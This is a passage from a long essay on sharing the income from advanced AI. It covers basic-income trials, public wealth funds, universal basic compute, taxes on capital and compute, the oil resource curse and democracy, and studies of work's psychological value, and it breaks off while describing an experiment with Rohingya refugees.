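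Poverty alone can't explain the differences in well-being. The Americans were poorer than the Germans and gained less, but the Kenyans were far poorer than either and did gain. Bohmann and colleagues think gains depend mainly on whether recipients can use the money to change their own lives. The average American household in the study had three people, so if they shared the $1,000 equally, each had about $333. Each German at first had the whole €1,200. Germans also have nearly universal health insurance and a stronger safety net, so less of the money had to cover medical bills and emergencies. At the start, 94 percent of the German participants were working, compared with 58 percent of the Americans.

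This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by paying similar people in different ways. The two groups also joined for different reasons. More than two million Germans signed up for a well-publicized basic-income trial, while the American invitations promised only "$50 or more". Germans who got nothing may have rated their lives lower out of disappointment, which would exaggerate the recipients' gains. Bohmann and colleagues think disappointment is unlikely to explain their results.

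The job market may also matter. Recipients in Texas cut back on work more than those in Illinois, and Vivalt and colleagues mention that employment was growing faster in Texas. People may be more willing to leave a job if they expect to find another easily.

### When there are few jobs to leave

All these people lived in economies where others still earned wages, and most of them could hope to find paid work themselves. Bohmann and colleagues think that keeping their jobs probably helped the German recipients' mental health, because a job provides company, status and daily structure. In WU Vienna's *Basic Income* (2026), many recipients said that the safety net improved their bargaining position at work, but it would not give that advantage to someone no employer needs. The pilot can't show whether €1,200 a month would help people without work as much in a society where most wages had disappeared.

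The experiments also used outside money, and nobody's taxes went up to pay for them. In the German project, about 140,000 donors funded the payments to 122 people, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. A government that taxed wages to fund a basic income would lose revenue as people worked less, and the higher taxes might discourage work further. If machines earned most of the income and the government taxed that instead, it would lose much less when someone stopped working.

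The effect on work therefore matters mostly for the transition, which Kinder calls the "messy middle". In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) reasonably cites the small drop in hours in the OpenResearch study as evidence that unconditional payments do not inevitably make people unwilling to work. But during the transition, a payment to everyone would also go to high earners, who reduced their work more in the American evidence. None of these experiments tested a payment close to an engineer's salary.

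Payments to a few scattered people can't change prices, so only the Kenyan trial offers much evidence on how a basic income affects them. Banerjee and colleagues found no clear change in consumer prices at nearby markets, though their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful rise. Landowners, however, estimated that their land had gained more value than their households had received in total payments. Some of that gain reflected new buildings and other improvements, but some probably reflected a belief that the same land would now sell for more. Most villagers benefited because they owned land. In a city where most people rent, a similar rise would pass part of a basic income on to landlords. That could also happen in an automated economy, where land would still be scarce.

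In the American and German trials, the payments also raised recipients' incomes relative to those of the people around them, which a payment to everyone could not do. This may explain some of the German gain in well-being. The Kenyan villagers became less depressed even though all their neighbors got the same payment, so getting ahead of others isn't the only benefit. But much of their improvement may have come from relief from hunger, which would matter less in rich countries, where most people already have enough to eat.

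The pandemic in Kenya is the closest thing to a test of what cash does when everyone's earnings fall. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found modestly less hunger, sickness and depression in the villages that received payments. The extra income from the new businesses had disappeared. According to J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya*, the 12-year payments had the most durable effects, but none of the payments fully made up for lost income. GiveDirectly had set them to cover only the most basic needs. A payment meant to replace most people's wages would have to be much larger relative to their previous earnings.

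## How could the income from AI be shared?

A payment meant to replace most people's wages would have to come from the income that machines generate. Proposals for sharing that income would give people cash, free services, dividends from a state fund, shares of their own, or computing power. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, rank most of these by how much control they give people over the capital as well as its income.

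Under a universal basic income, people influence capital only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund whose returns pay for public services or dividends to citizens. It gives people somewhat more control, because the state can vote as a shareholder and still collects dividends if a firm moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives everyone income-earning assets such as shares, so people can cast the votes and collect the dividends themselves.

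| | What people receive | Who controls the capital | Main risk to recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Cash | Private owners | A later government cuts the payment |
| Basic services | Housing, food, health care | Private owners or the state | Little choice |
| State fund | Dividends or services | The state | Politicians misuse the fund |
| Universal basic capital | Shares | Each person | Selling early or investing badly |
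| Universal basic compute | Computing time | Usually the chip owners | The price of compute falls |

Trammell and Ho compare the choice between paying people a basic income and buying shares for them to the choice between giving poor people cash and giving them food stamps. Someone with a basic income could spend part of it on shares, so the state needs a reason to buy the shares for them. Trammell and Ho offer three reasons. People used to living on wages might save too little. Widespread ownership might protect everybody from a few very powerful owners. And a state fund might invest more cheaply than individuals can, especially in private firms that accept only large investors.

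### Cash and free services

Elon Musk wants the federal government to send out checks for a "universal high income", according to *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026). Trammell and Ho regard this as an ordinary basic income in a much richer economy. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) calculates that paying every American $15,000 a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than $5 trillion. That is nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest, and about a sixth of what the economy produces. If production grew tenfold, the same share would pay everyone $150,000 a year.

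Musk has also said that there will be no poverty in the future and so no need to save. That is risky advice, because savings would protect people if the growth came without the checks.

Universal basic services would cover all basic needs directly, including food and housing, which even Norway and Sweden don't provide free to everyone. Free services protect people from rising prices. If landlords responded to a basic income by raising rents $300 a month, tenants would lose that much of their payment, but someone with a free public flat would lose nothing. But a person who would rather have a smaller flat and travel more couldn't make that trade.

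Some politicians would rather pay for jobs. The US congressman Greg Casar proposes taxing AI providers, at a higher rate when the customer is a big corporation, and using the money to employ people who have lost work. The public may agree with him. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans how to make sure people had an income in a future where machines do almost all paid work. A guaranteed public job was chosen by 39 percent, and a monthly payment to every adult by 31 percent. Dynan and colleagues think care for children and old people would suit such a program better than the construction work of the 1930s, which now takes more skill and equipment.

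### A public stake in AI

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a paper in April 2026. It describes the paper's ideas as "early and exploratory" on the introductory page, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The fund would invest in AI firms and related businesses and pay the returns to US citizens, according to OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains*. The paper also suggests robot taxes and a four-day week, as The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports. In June, President Trump spoke of "giving back something to the public", which he said would make the public "very rich" (Fortune, 2026).

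How much each person would receive depends on the size of the public's stake in AI companies. OraCore contrasts OpenAI's idea with Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a 50 percent stock tax. If AI companies were worth $10 trillion and paid out 4 percent of that each year, a 5 percent stake would bring each American about $60 a year, and a 50 percent stake about $590. Both amounts are well below Alaska's oil dividend, though they would grow if AI companies came to earn a large part of national income.

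The government already has something like a stake, because it collects 21 percent of corporate profits in tax. If a company makes $100, it keeps $79 after that tax, and a 5 percent shareholder is entitled to $3.95. A free 5 percent stake would therefore be worth about as much to the public as raising the tax rate to 25 percent. A 50 percent stake would be equivalent to raising it to 60.5 percent.

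Ownership could still work better than a tax. Dynan and colleagues argue that a later Congress would find it harder to give up shares than to cut a tax rate. Companies also work hard to reduce their taxable profits, but they do so to increase shareholders' returns, and the public would be a shareholder. People might also see a dividend as income from something they own rather than as a handout.

If the government borrowed to buy shares for a public fund, taxpayers would lose money when the shares did badly. A fund that bought only AI companies would have to decide which companies qualify, and it would miss gains that went to those companies' customers. It would also have to choose between voting on company policy, which invites political favoritism, and staying out of it.

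Individual accounts would avoid some of these problems. Altman told the podcaster Theo Von that he used to be excited about basic income but would now like everyone to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" (Rajan). Accounts could hold shares that people are free to sell, or claims on a state fund that nobody can sell or borrow against. With the first kind, an 18-year-old could lose everything on a bad investment. Dynan and colleagues note that the second kind is safer but might not feel like ownership.

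The bigger difficulty with a fund is the amount of capital it needs. At a 4 percent return, paying one person $15,000 a year takes $375,000. Doing this for 340 million Americans would take about $128 trillion, or roughly four years of national output. A tax can pay people out of this year's income, but a fund has to acquire the assets first. That's a good reason to start one early, while shares in the companies that might profit from AI are still relatively cheap.

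Peter Dorman's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (Jacobin, 2026) argues for taking AI out of private ownership entirely. Dorman prefers purpose trusts to a single state owner. A purpose trust holds a company to pursue a stated aim, such as better medical research, rather than to enrich anyone. Several trusts with different aims could coexist, so no government alone would decide what AI is for. But trusts that put other purposes ahead of profit would have less money to distribute, so this plan would probably do more to change what AI companies do than to replace wages.

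### A slice of the world's compute

In 2024, Altman suggested universal basic compute, in which everyone would get a share of the computing power behind a future AI model to use, sell or give away. He had earlier been enthusiastic about basic income, and later came to prefer ownership.

At present such a share would be worth about $30 a year. The world's AI compute is roughly 10²² operations per second. Divided among 8.2 billion people, that gives each person about 1.2 trillion operations per second, or one eight-hundredth of an H100 chip. An H100 rented out all year at the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour brings in about $24,000, and one eight-hundredth of that is $30. The table repeats the calculation with the estimates of the chip stock given earlier.

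| World's AI compute | People per H100 | Chip time per person per year | Value per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations per second | 800 | 11 hours | $30 |
| End of 2025 (20 million H100s) | 410 | 21 hours | $59 |
| End of 2026, if growth held (53 million H100s) | 155 | 57 hours | $155 |

Even these amounts are too high, because the rent also has to pay for electricity, buildings and new chips. The amounts would be much less equal if each country shared only the rent from compute on its own soil. The United States had 72 percent of the 2025 stock, so Americans would get about $1,000 each, and everybody else would get an average of about $17.

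If people can sell their compute, the grant amounts to cash whose value depends on the price of compute. Most people would probably sell, since few have a use for 57 hours on a data-center chip and nearly everyone needs money. What they'd receive over time depends on how the government defines the grant. A right to 57 hours a year would lose half its value if the rental price of compute halved, while a right to a fixed fraction of all compute would gain value if the world's supply grew faster than the price fell. If compute earned most of the world's income, that fraction would be very valuable. If most of the income went to landowners or the owners of the best models instead, people would be better off with a share of all income.

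If people can't sell the compute they are granted, it becomes a benefit in kind, like food stamps. A tenant who is behind on the rent could use it to ask an AI for advice but not to pay the landlord. The grant would also do little to equalize contests between people with different amounts of compute, and the rich could still buy more. If one side has ten units, the other has one, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total, giving each side another unit raises the weaker side's chance from 9 percent to 15 percent.

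A compute grant is clearly better than cash only when money can't buy access, for example if companies reserve their best models for selected customers. Even then, people would need a right to use a good model as well as time on a chip.

### What to tax when wages shrink

Governments now rely heavily on taxing wages. On the imaginary island of 100 workers, a 30 percent wage tax at first raises $1.8 million, or 18 percent of the island's income. After AI triples total income, the tax raises $2.7 million, or 9 percent. In the last column, the tax still raises $2.7 million, but that is less than 1 percent of income. The government would have more money than before, but it could no longer pay for anything whose cost grows with the economy.

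The US government could collect less tax on the extra income from AI if that income goes to owners of capital rather than workers, because it taxes capital more lightly than work. In the most disruptive future that Dynan and colleagues consider, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. They assume an average tax rate of 15 percent on that income, compared with 25.9 percent on the income of the richest fifth today. After 30 years, federal debt is lower by 49 percent of GDP than it would otherwise be. If the richest fifth had received the same extra income partly as pay, debt would have been lower by 94 percent of GDP.

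Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, think AI may gradually erode the two main things governments tax, wages and consumption. In the first of the two stages they expect, machines replace workers but people still do most of the consuming, so governments could rely mainly on taxing consumption.

A consumption tax collects from people who live on wealth without penalizing those who invest. Suppose an owner has $100 that could earn 10 percent a year. A 20 percent tax on spending leaves $80 to spend today or $538 in 20 years, so waiting multiplies the money 6.7 times. A 20 percent tax on the yearly return would cut that to 4.7 times. But a consumption tax takes a larger share of income from poor people, because they spend most of what they have. To offset this, the government could exempt a modest amount of spending or, as Korinek and Lockwood propose, use the revenue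 for a basic income.

In the second stage, AI systems also use more and more of what they produce, for example to build data centers. A tax on human spending collects nothing from that, so governments would have to tax the machines more directly. A higher tax would raise more revenue at first but less later. Suppose a $100 stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year if the owners reinvest everything. A tax of 10 percent of its value raises $12 at the end of the first year, and a tax of 5 percent raises $6. But the lower tax lets the stock grow faster, and after about 13 years it raises more each year than the higher one. The better rate depends on how long people can wait for the revenue.

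Land is attractive to tax because nobody can move it abroad or produce less of it. But less than 5 percent of income today comes from natural resources, so even a tax that took all of it wouldn't pay for the $15,000 basic income. Land taxes would raise far more if land became as scarce as Barnett fears.

Another option is to tax compute and AI services. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Casar argues for taxing AI because employers pay payroll taxes on workers but not on the software that replaces them. In the United States, those taxes add roughly 15 percent to the cost of employing someone. A tax on AI would narrow that gap, but it would also raise costs for a hospital that uses AI to read scans and plans no layoffs. The surcharge would have to be a percentage of the price, because the cost of an answer is falling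 at least ninefold a year and a fixed fee per token could soon exceed the price of the answer.

### Who would pay a tax on capital?

Trammell and Patel's steep tax on capital would have to be worldwide, because owners could otherwise move their investments to wherever the tax is lowest. Albrecht objects that workers would pay much of it, because people invest less when a tax lowers their returns, and workers with fewer machines produce and earn less.

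In an extreme version of Albrecht's argument, workers lose more than the government collects. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which workers get $67 and owners $33. The elasticity of substitution is 1, and investors insist on a 4 percent return after tax. If the government takes half of all capital income, machines have to earn 8 percent before tax. Investors let the stock of machines shrink by about 65 percent, until the remaining ones are scarce enough to earn that much. Output drops to $71 and wages to $47, while the tax raises $12. If the government gave all of that to workers, they would have $59, less than their original $67.

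Real investors would probably accept a somewhat lower return, and the stock of machines would take decades to shrink this far. Taxing some kinds of capital income is also less likely to reduce investment. Owners can't undo investments they have already made, and a company that earns far more than it needs to justify an investment will still invest if the government takes part of the excess. Dynan and colleagues assume that these two kinds of income would make up half of the capital income from AI.

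Albrecht's objection is much weaker under full automation, because a tax on capital can't lower wages if people no longer earn them. Even in Restrepo's model, where people keep working, wages after AGI don't depend on the amount of compute. A tax that slowed the building of data centers would therefore not lower wages, unless it also slowed the research that raises them. The tax would still slow economic growth, which would hurt people who live on a share of the economy's income.

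Trammell and Patel are therefore probably right about the world they describe, and Albrecht about the years before it. Imposing the steep tax too early would hurt the workers it is meant to help, but waiting too long might let the owners become powerful enough to block it.

### Promises and falling prices

AI companies could also share their gains voluntarily. Jang's *A free market solution to AI benefit sharing* describes a windfall clause, under which a firm commits in advance to donate a large share of its profits above some very high threshold. For example, a firm might promise 20 percent of any yearly profit above $100 billion. With a profit of $300 billion, it would owe $40 billion, or about $5 for each person in the world.

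Firms are most willing to make such a promise while nobody knows which of them will win, since most expect never to pay. But a firm that spent all its income on new data centers might report no large profit for many years. An informal promise would be weaker still. Trammell and Ho describe a world in which rich owners keep giving money to everyone else because they expect it of one another. They add that, as far as they know, nobody proposes relying on this.

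Jang proposes sharing much of the income through falling prices. Central banks, which usually try to keep prices rising slowly, would instead aim for steady growth in total spending. If spending grew by 4 percent a year and output by 10 percent, prices would fall by about 5 percent a year, so a pensioner with a fixed income could buy more each year without any new program.

This helps only people who have some money, and only if firms pass their lower costs on to customers. The blog Continuations therefore treats keeping markets competitive and maintaining people's purchasing power, through something like a basic income, as the two decisive policies. Cheap goods make redistribution easier, because a smaller payment buys a decent life, but they don't make beach houses or city land cheap.

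### Choosing before anyone knows

Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers from Google and Google DeepMind. They judge each policy by its effects on people's welfare and resilience, its effects on their agency and democratic power, how well it would last across different futures, and how feasible it is. These criteria conflict. Cash is easy to send but gives people little power over the economy, while ownership gives them more power but takes longer to set up.

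A Google DeepMind research paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, compares 24 policies across scenarios ranging from mild disruption to an economy with almost no human labor, and recommends building on a negative income tax. With such a tax, someone with no earnings might get $15,000 a year, and the payment would shrink by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A person who earned $10,000 would get $10,000 from the government, and one who earned $30,000 would get nothing.

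The advantage of a negative income tax is that payments would adjust as jobs and wages changed. If most people kept good jobs, the program would stay fairly small. If wages disappeared, nearly everyone would get the full amount, and it would in effect become a basic income. This reasoning is a better argument for the policy than its place in the paper's ranking, which comes from an automated scoring method. A negative income tax also doesn't specify where the money would come from.

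Anthropic proposes changing government policies as unemployment rises. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei first recommends collecting better data and slowing job losses through measures such as insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, he would consider investment accounts for everyone, or a basic income paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains.

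Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes different measures at different unemployment rates. At about 5 percent, the government would expand existing investment accounts, which can currently hold only index funds, and let them hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 percent, it would prioritize more generous unemployment insurance. Basic income and sovereign wealth funds appear only at unprecedented levels of unemployment, where Anthropic says it is less certain of the answers.

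Governments could write such thresholds into law, so that help would arrive without a new political fight. Dynan and colleagues suggest, for example, that the state could start buying stocks once capital's share of income passed a set level. When help arrived would depend heavily on the measure chosen. In late 2026, American unemployment was only 4.0 percent, while labor's share of income was the lowest on record by one measure and much less alarming by others. A law based on that record-low measure might already have taken effect, while one based on unemployment would not have.

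### Countries that own little AI

Most of these plans would share income only within one country. OpenAI's fund would pay US citizens, and Musk's checks would come from the US government. Korinek considers income distribution between countries the most severe part of the problem.

The World Bank is more hopeful about the near future. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that poor countries can benefit without building huge models, by adapting cheap tools to local languages and needs. For instance, a farmer might get better weather forecasts by text message. IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) reports that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. Generative AI could make another 16.2 percent of jobs in developing economies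 noticeably more productive, nearly as large a share as in rich ones.

Those figures cover present-day AI and the jobs it could take over directly, so they leave out the garment jobs that a poor country could lose to robot factories abroad. Cheap tools would help the country's doctors and farmers, but they wouldn't bring back the customers its garment factories had lost.

A country without AI companies can still tax the AI that its people use. Irwin and colleagues' surcharge applies at the point of sale, so a government could collect it even when the data center is abroad, just as it collects consumption taxes on imported goods. But a high tax on AI services would discourage the adoption that the World Bank recommends, and a country whose exports had collapsed would have less consumption to tax.

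The other option is to buy foreign shares, as Trammell told Patel. Suppose a country with an income of $2,000 per person invests 2 percent of it, or $40 per person, in them every year. After 20 years at a return of 5 percent, the fund would hold about $1,300 per person. If automation pushed returns up to 15 percent, it would hold about $4,100, twice the country's yearly income per person, and could pay out several hundred dollars per person a year and still grow. The fund would therefore do best if automation raised returns, which is also when the country would need it most. A government that can't yet pay its nurses would struggle to find the $40, so aid for the poorest countries might do more good as shares than as cash.

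## Would the sharing last once labor has little value?

Every plan for sharing the income from AI depends on a government that keeps paying people, or at least keeps protecting what they own. Governments have so far had practical reasons to look after workers, who paid much of the tax, served in the army and could halt production by striking. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly for such reasons. Industry needed workers who could read and lived in cities, and such workers could strike more easily if they had no political representation. If machines did the work, people could no longer threaten to strike, and a later government might stop the payments.

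### What a strike is worth

Workers could lose most of their bargaining power even if Restrepo is right that total wages would hold up, as the earlier example of a bookkeeper and a plumber shows. Before AI, nobody can produce anything without plumbing, so a strike by the plumber cuts output from 1 to 0 and the bookkeeper loses everything too. With 95 units of compute, the same strike cuts output only from 25 to 24. The missing unit equals the plumber's own wage, so nobody else loses anything. That wage is twice what the plumber earned before AI.

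*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that governments also need people to carry out their orders. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who treats their families badly risks a coup. Automated police and armies would remove that check. People would still be able to vote, but an election protects them only if the losers give up power.

### The intelligence curse

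Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies that get their income from AI will lose their incentive to invest in people. Today, a government that builds schools later collects more tax from better-paid workers, and a software company offers free meals because its engineers could leave. Neither would get much in return for this spending once AI did the work. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but doubt anyone powerful would have a reason to fund the schools.

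They model this on the resource curse, in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to be badly governed and leave most of their people poor. They expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil eventually runs out and oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries. They suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

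### What oil has done to governments

The best-supported finding about the resource curse is that oil helps dictatorships survive. According to Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but after that, countries without oil were almost three times as likely to. The usual explanation is that a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. Ross describes an experiment that fits this account, in which 1,863 Indonesian villagers monitored officials more closely when the experiment involved taxation, but not when it involved a windfall.

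*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) is the main challenge to this finding. Lasting differences between countries that researchers can't observe might explain both their reliance on oil and their lack of democracy. Using data that go back to 1800, Haber and Menaldo found no resource curse. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data and found no curse before the late 1970s but a strong one afterwards. Foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments took over the industry and collected the money themselves.

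That timing supports the idea that it matters who receives the income. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* uses geology, which no government chooses, to test for cause and effect, and finds that oil production impedes democracy while raising income per person. However, Schmoll and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still don't agree that the curse exists, though they consider the evidence that oil stabilizes dictatorships substantial.

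Oil seems to do less harm in countries that are already democratic. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, compared 12 countries that had an oil boom with similar ones that had not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run after their oil discoveries peaked, but India and Colombia, which were already highly democratic, did not.

In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) found a similar pattern within Brazil, where a fixed formula gives some towns a share of the income from offshore oil. The money helped local politicians win reelection mainly in towns with weak institutions, where they spent more on public jobs and on their own campaigns.

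Norway is the best-known success. When it discovered oil, it had little corruption and had been a stable democracy since 1905. Its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. This is encouraging for countries that are democratic before most of their income comes from AI. But about 70 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and Norway still needs its nurses, engineers and soldiers. No oil state has been able to do without its people, so we can't tell from Norway whether a democracy would survive if it could.

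Some dictatorships have also shared their oil money. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog think oil-rich rulers become generous when an organized mass movement threatens to overthrow them. They compare many countries and find that, 15 years after such a threat began, oil states that faced one had secondary school enrollment 15 percentage points higher than oil states that didn't.

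So people have won a share of national income even when their labor wasn't its main source. But rulers in these cases feared a revolt, and Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolts hopeless. They also think a ruler who had bought off the public could later return to repression. Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic on that point, because taking benefits away gives opponents something to rally around. That would protect people only as long as the government still feared organized opposition.

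### Losing influence everywhere at once

Kulveit and colleagues think people's economic, political and cultural influence would weaken together, so people might be unable to use one kind to protect another, for example by voting for laws that preserve their income.

Suppose a company replaces workers with AI and its profits rise. It spends some of the extra money lobbying against limits on AI and some on advertising that makes AI seem normal. Friendlier laws and attitudes then let it replace more people. Those people have less money to spend, so other companies have less reason to make what they want. They also get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, which makes it harder for them to organize or to judge what the government is doing. All of this can happen without anyone planning it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

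Redistribution could give people enough money but weaken their political position. A government funded by taxes on its citizens depends on them. If they lived on government payments instead, they would depend on the government, which could threaten to cut off protesters. The oil evidence gives this some support, since the oil curse appeared when governments began to collect the oil money themselves. A state fund that owned much of the AI industry would put a government in a similar position. I think this is a serious objection to relying on state payments alone, though not a reason to leave people without an income.

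Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include the forces that would speed up this process but leave out those that would slow it. People who lose their jobs or their autonomy tend to organize. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. The recent local votes against data centers are another example. Jedlička also expects the European Union, with its stronger protections for workers, to absorb the shock better than the United States.

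Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. But the screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed their scripts, and the machine breakers' direct impact was mostly short-lived. Resistance is likely to be most effective during the transition, so its results may depend on whether people win lasting protections before their labor loses its value.

### The comparison with pensioners

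Trammell and Ho reply that this worry may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large payments to old, disabled and destitute people, although few employers want their labor. Each rich taxpayer might prefer not to contribute, but the others pay for courts that punish anyone who cheats on their taxes. Trammell and Ho see no reason in principle why such an arrangement couldn't last indefinitely.

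The comparison shows that people don't need to be productive to receive support, but pensioners have other advantages that might not survive full automation.

- **They vote.** People without jobs would have this advantage too, and they could be a majority rather than a minority.
- **They have working relatives.** Without public pensions, many workers would have to support their parents themselves. Under full automation, the relatives might have no wages either.
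- **They used to work.** Many people think pensioners have earned their pensions. A generation that had never had jobs couldn't make that claim.
- **Workers expect to join them.** A 30-year-old who pays for pensions and disability benefits may need both one day. The owners of the machines might never expect to need a basic income.

Foreign aid is a less encouraging comparison. Poor people abroad can't vote in rich countries and most have no relatives there, and rich countries spend far less on them than on their own pensioners. This suggests that sharing depends more on votes and personal ties than on general kindness.

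On the other hand, sharing would become much cheaper. If production grew tenfold, the $15,000 basic income would take less than 2 percent of it, compared with about a sixth today. Owners might accept such a small cost to avoid conflict, but they would have less reason to let the payment grow with the economy.

Smith makes a more limited prediction in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, that governments would step in before people starved. He suggests that a government could simply tax the owners of AI, and he thinks owners with robot armies would be unlikely to overthrow the government. But he also mentions a famine in late 19th-century India that killed millions and was probably made worse by growing cash crops for distant buyers. India was then under British rule, and the people who starved couldn't vote the government out. Smith's prediction is therefore reasonable for democracies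 that remain democratic, but it covers only survival, which is far less than a fair share of a very rich economy.

### Owning the machines

For these reasons, some people want citizens to control capital as well as receive income from it. Trammell and Ho suggest that widespread ownership might offer protection, and compare this idea to the American Founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects the owners' neighbors too. Shares would also keep paying dividends if a later government cut the basic income.

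But a share is a legal claim, and it is worthless if the courts stop enforcing it. Trammell and Ho therefore consider an extreme case, in which each citizen owns some valuable equipment fitted with a switch that can shut it down or even destroy it. Citizens could then withhold their machines, as workers withhold their labor in a strike. Trammell and Ho mean this mainly as an illustration and warn that it would carry immense risks if done badly. For example, a criminal who gained control of the switches could turn off a hospital's power.

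Switching off machines might also give people less leverage than a strike does today. If citizens owned half of the 95 units of compute in the earlier example and shut down their half, output would fall by nearly half. But each remaining unit would still produce 0.25, so the citizens would lose income and the other owners would lose nothing. A shutdown would hurt other people if it stopped something they couldn't quickly replace, such as the power grid or a port. A small stake in an essential system could therefore give people more leverage than a large stake in ordinary computing.

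Compute held by citizens has another weakness, because most of the chips sit in data centers that companies run. If people left their hours unused in protest, a company could give those hours to someone else unless the citizens had a physical switch to turn off the chips. People might gain more by using the compute. If everyone had the 57 hours a year calculated earlier, a union of a million members could keep about 6,500 H100 chips running all year, slightly more than Britain's Isambard-AI has. The union could use them to check the government's claims or prepare lawsuits, and its members would rely less on AI that companies or the state control. But Google owns more than 700 times as much computing power, so the union would be badly outmatched in any contest that depended on compute alone.

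People would lose even this modest leverage if they sold their right to compute outright. If they sold only one year's hours, they could still withhold the next year's. Selling the right would often make sense for each person, because one person's share hardly affects the balance of power, but if most people did so, ownership would become concentrated again.

The law could let people sell each year's compute hours but not the right to future ones, much as Americans can't borrow against their Social Security. People would then depend on the government to keep enforcing that rule, although giving them compute was partly meant to make them less dependent on the government.

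## Can people have meaning and standing without being economically needed?

Even if governments kept their promises and everyone had a secure income from shares, compute or a basic income, people without jobs would still lose the other things work provides. A job structures the day, brings people into contact with one another and lets them become good at something. It also gives them a position that strangers recognize and the knowledge that somebody needs their effort.

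Restrepo ends his paper with the last of these. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of today's workers stopped working, but that after AGI "we would not be missed". This could be true even of people with good jobs, such as the well-paid plumber in the earlier example, whose strike would leave nobody else worse off.

But few people think about their work on that scale. A supermarket could lose one cashier today without any effect on national output, but her colleagues and regular customers would notice. Restrepo expects that hospitality and live performance may remain human work, and people in those jobs could still be missed in the same way.

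### A village without work

In 1929 the textile mill at Marienthal, a village about 20 miles from Vienna, closed, and nearly every family lost wages. Researchers arrived about two years later. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes people who had the whole day free but did less with their free time than before the mill closed.

The village library lent 49 percent fewer books in 1931 than in 1929, although it had stopped charging for loans. Subscriptions to the main socialist newspaper fell by 60 percent between 1927 and 1930, although the unemployed paid a reduced price. Of 100 men, 88 wore no watch. One man filled in an hourly record of his day, and for the end of the morning he wrote only that "in the meantime midday comes around".

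The researchers watched the main street from a window and counted how often people stopped. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, but only about one-sixth of the women did. Many of the women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had a household to run. So people without a wage can still have a timetable and others who depend on them. This is only partly reassuring about AGI, because a robot that could do any paid job could also do the housework.

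Poverty may explain much of what happened in Marienthal. Incomes averaged a quarter of normal wages, and some families had gone two years without sugar in the house. Families that Jahoda and colleagues classed as "unbroken" had about 34 schillings a month for each adult or equivalent, while those in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. The study can't show how the same people would have lived without work but on full pay.

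Wishful thinking probably doesn't explain why the researchers found apathy. Clavey (2019) places their work within Austrian Marxist debates about the future of the working class, and many Marxists expected mass unemployment to make workers rebel.

### The same money with and without a job

*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that separated the effect of a job from the effect of its pay. The participants were 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, where the law bars refugees from formal jobs. The researchers randomly assigned each block of the camps to one of three groups for eight weeks.

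- In 33 blocks, participants got 50 taka a week (about $0.60) for answering a short survey.
- In another 33 blocks, they got 450 taka a week (about $5.30) for the same survey.
- In 83 blocks, they earned an average of 450 taka a week by working about three days.

The workers walked around their block four times a day and recorded what 15 neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours in all. They were told the information would help aid organizations plan their services.

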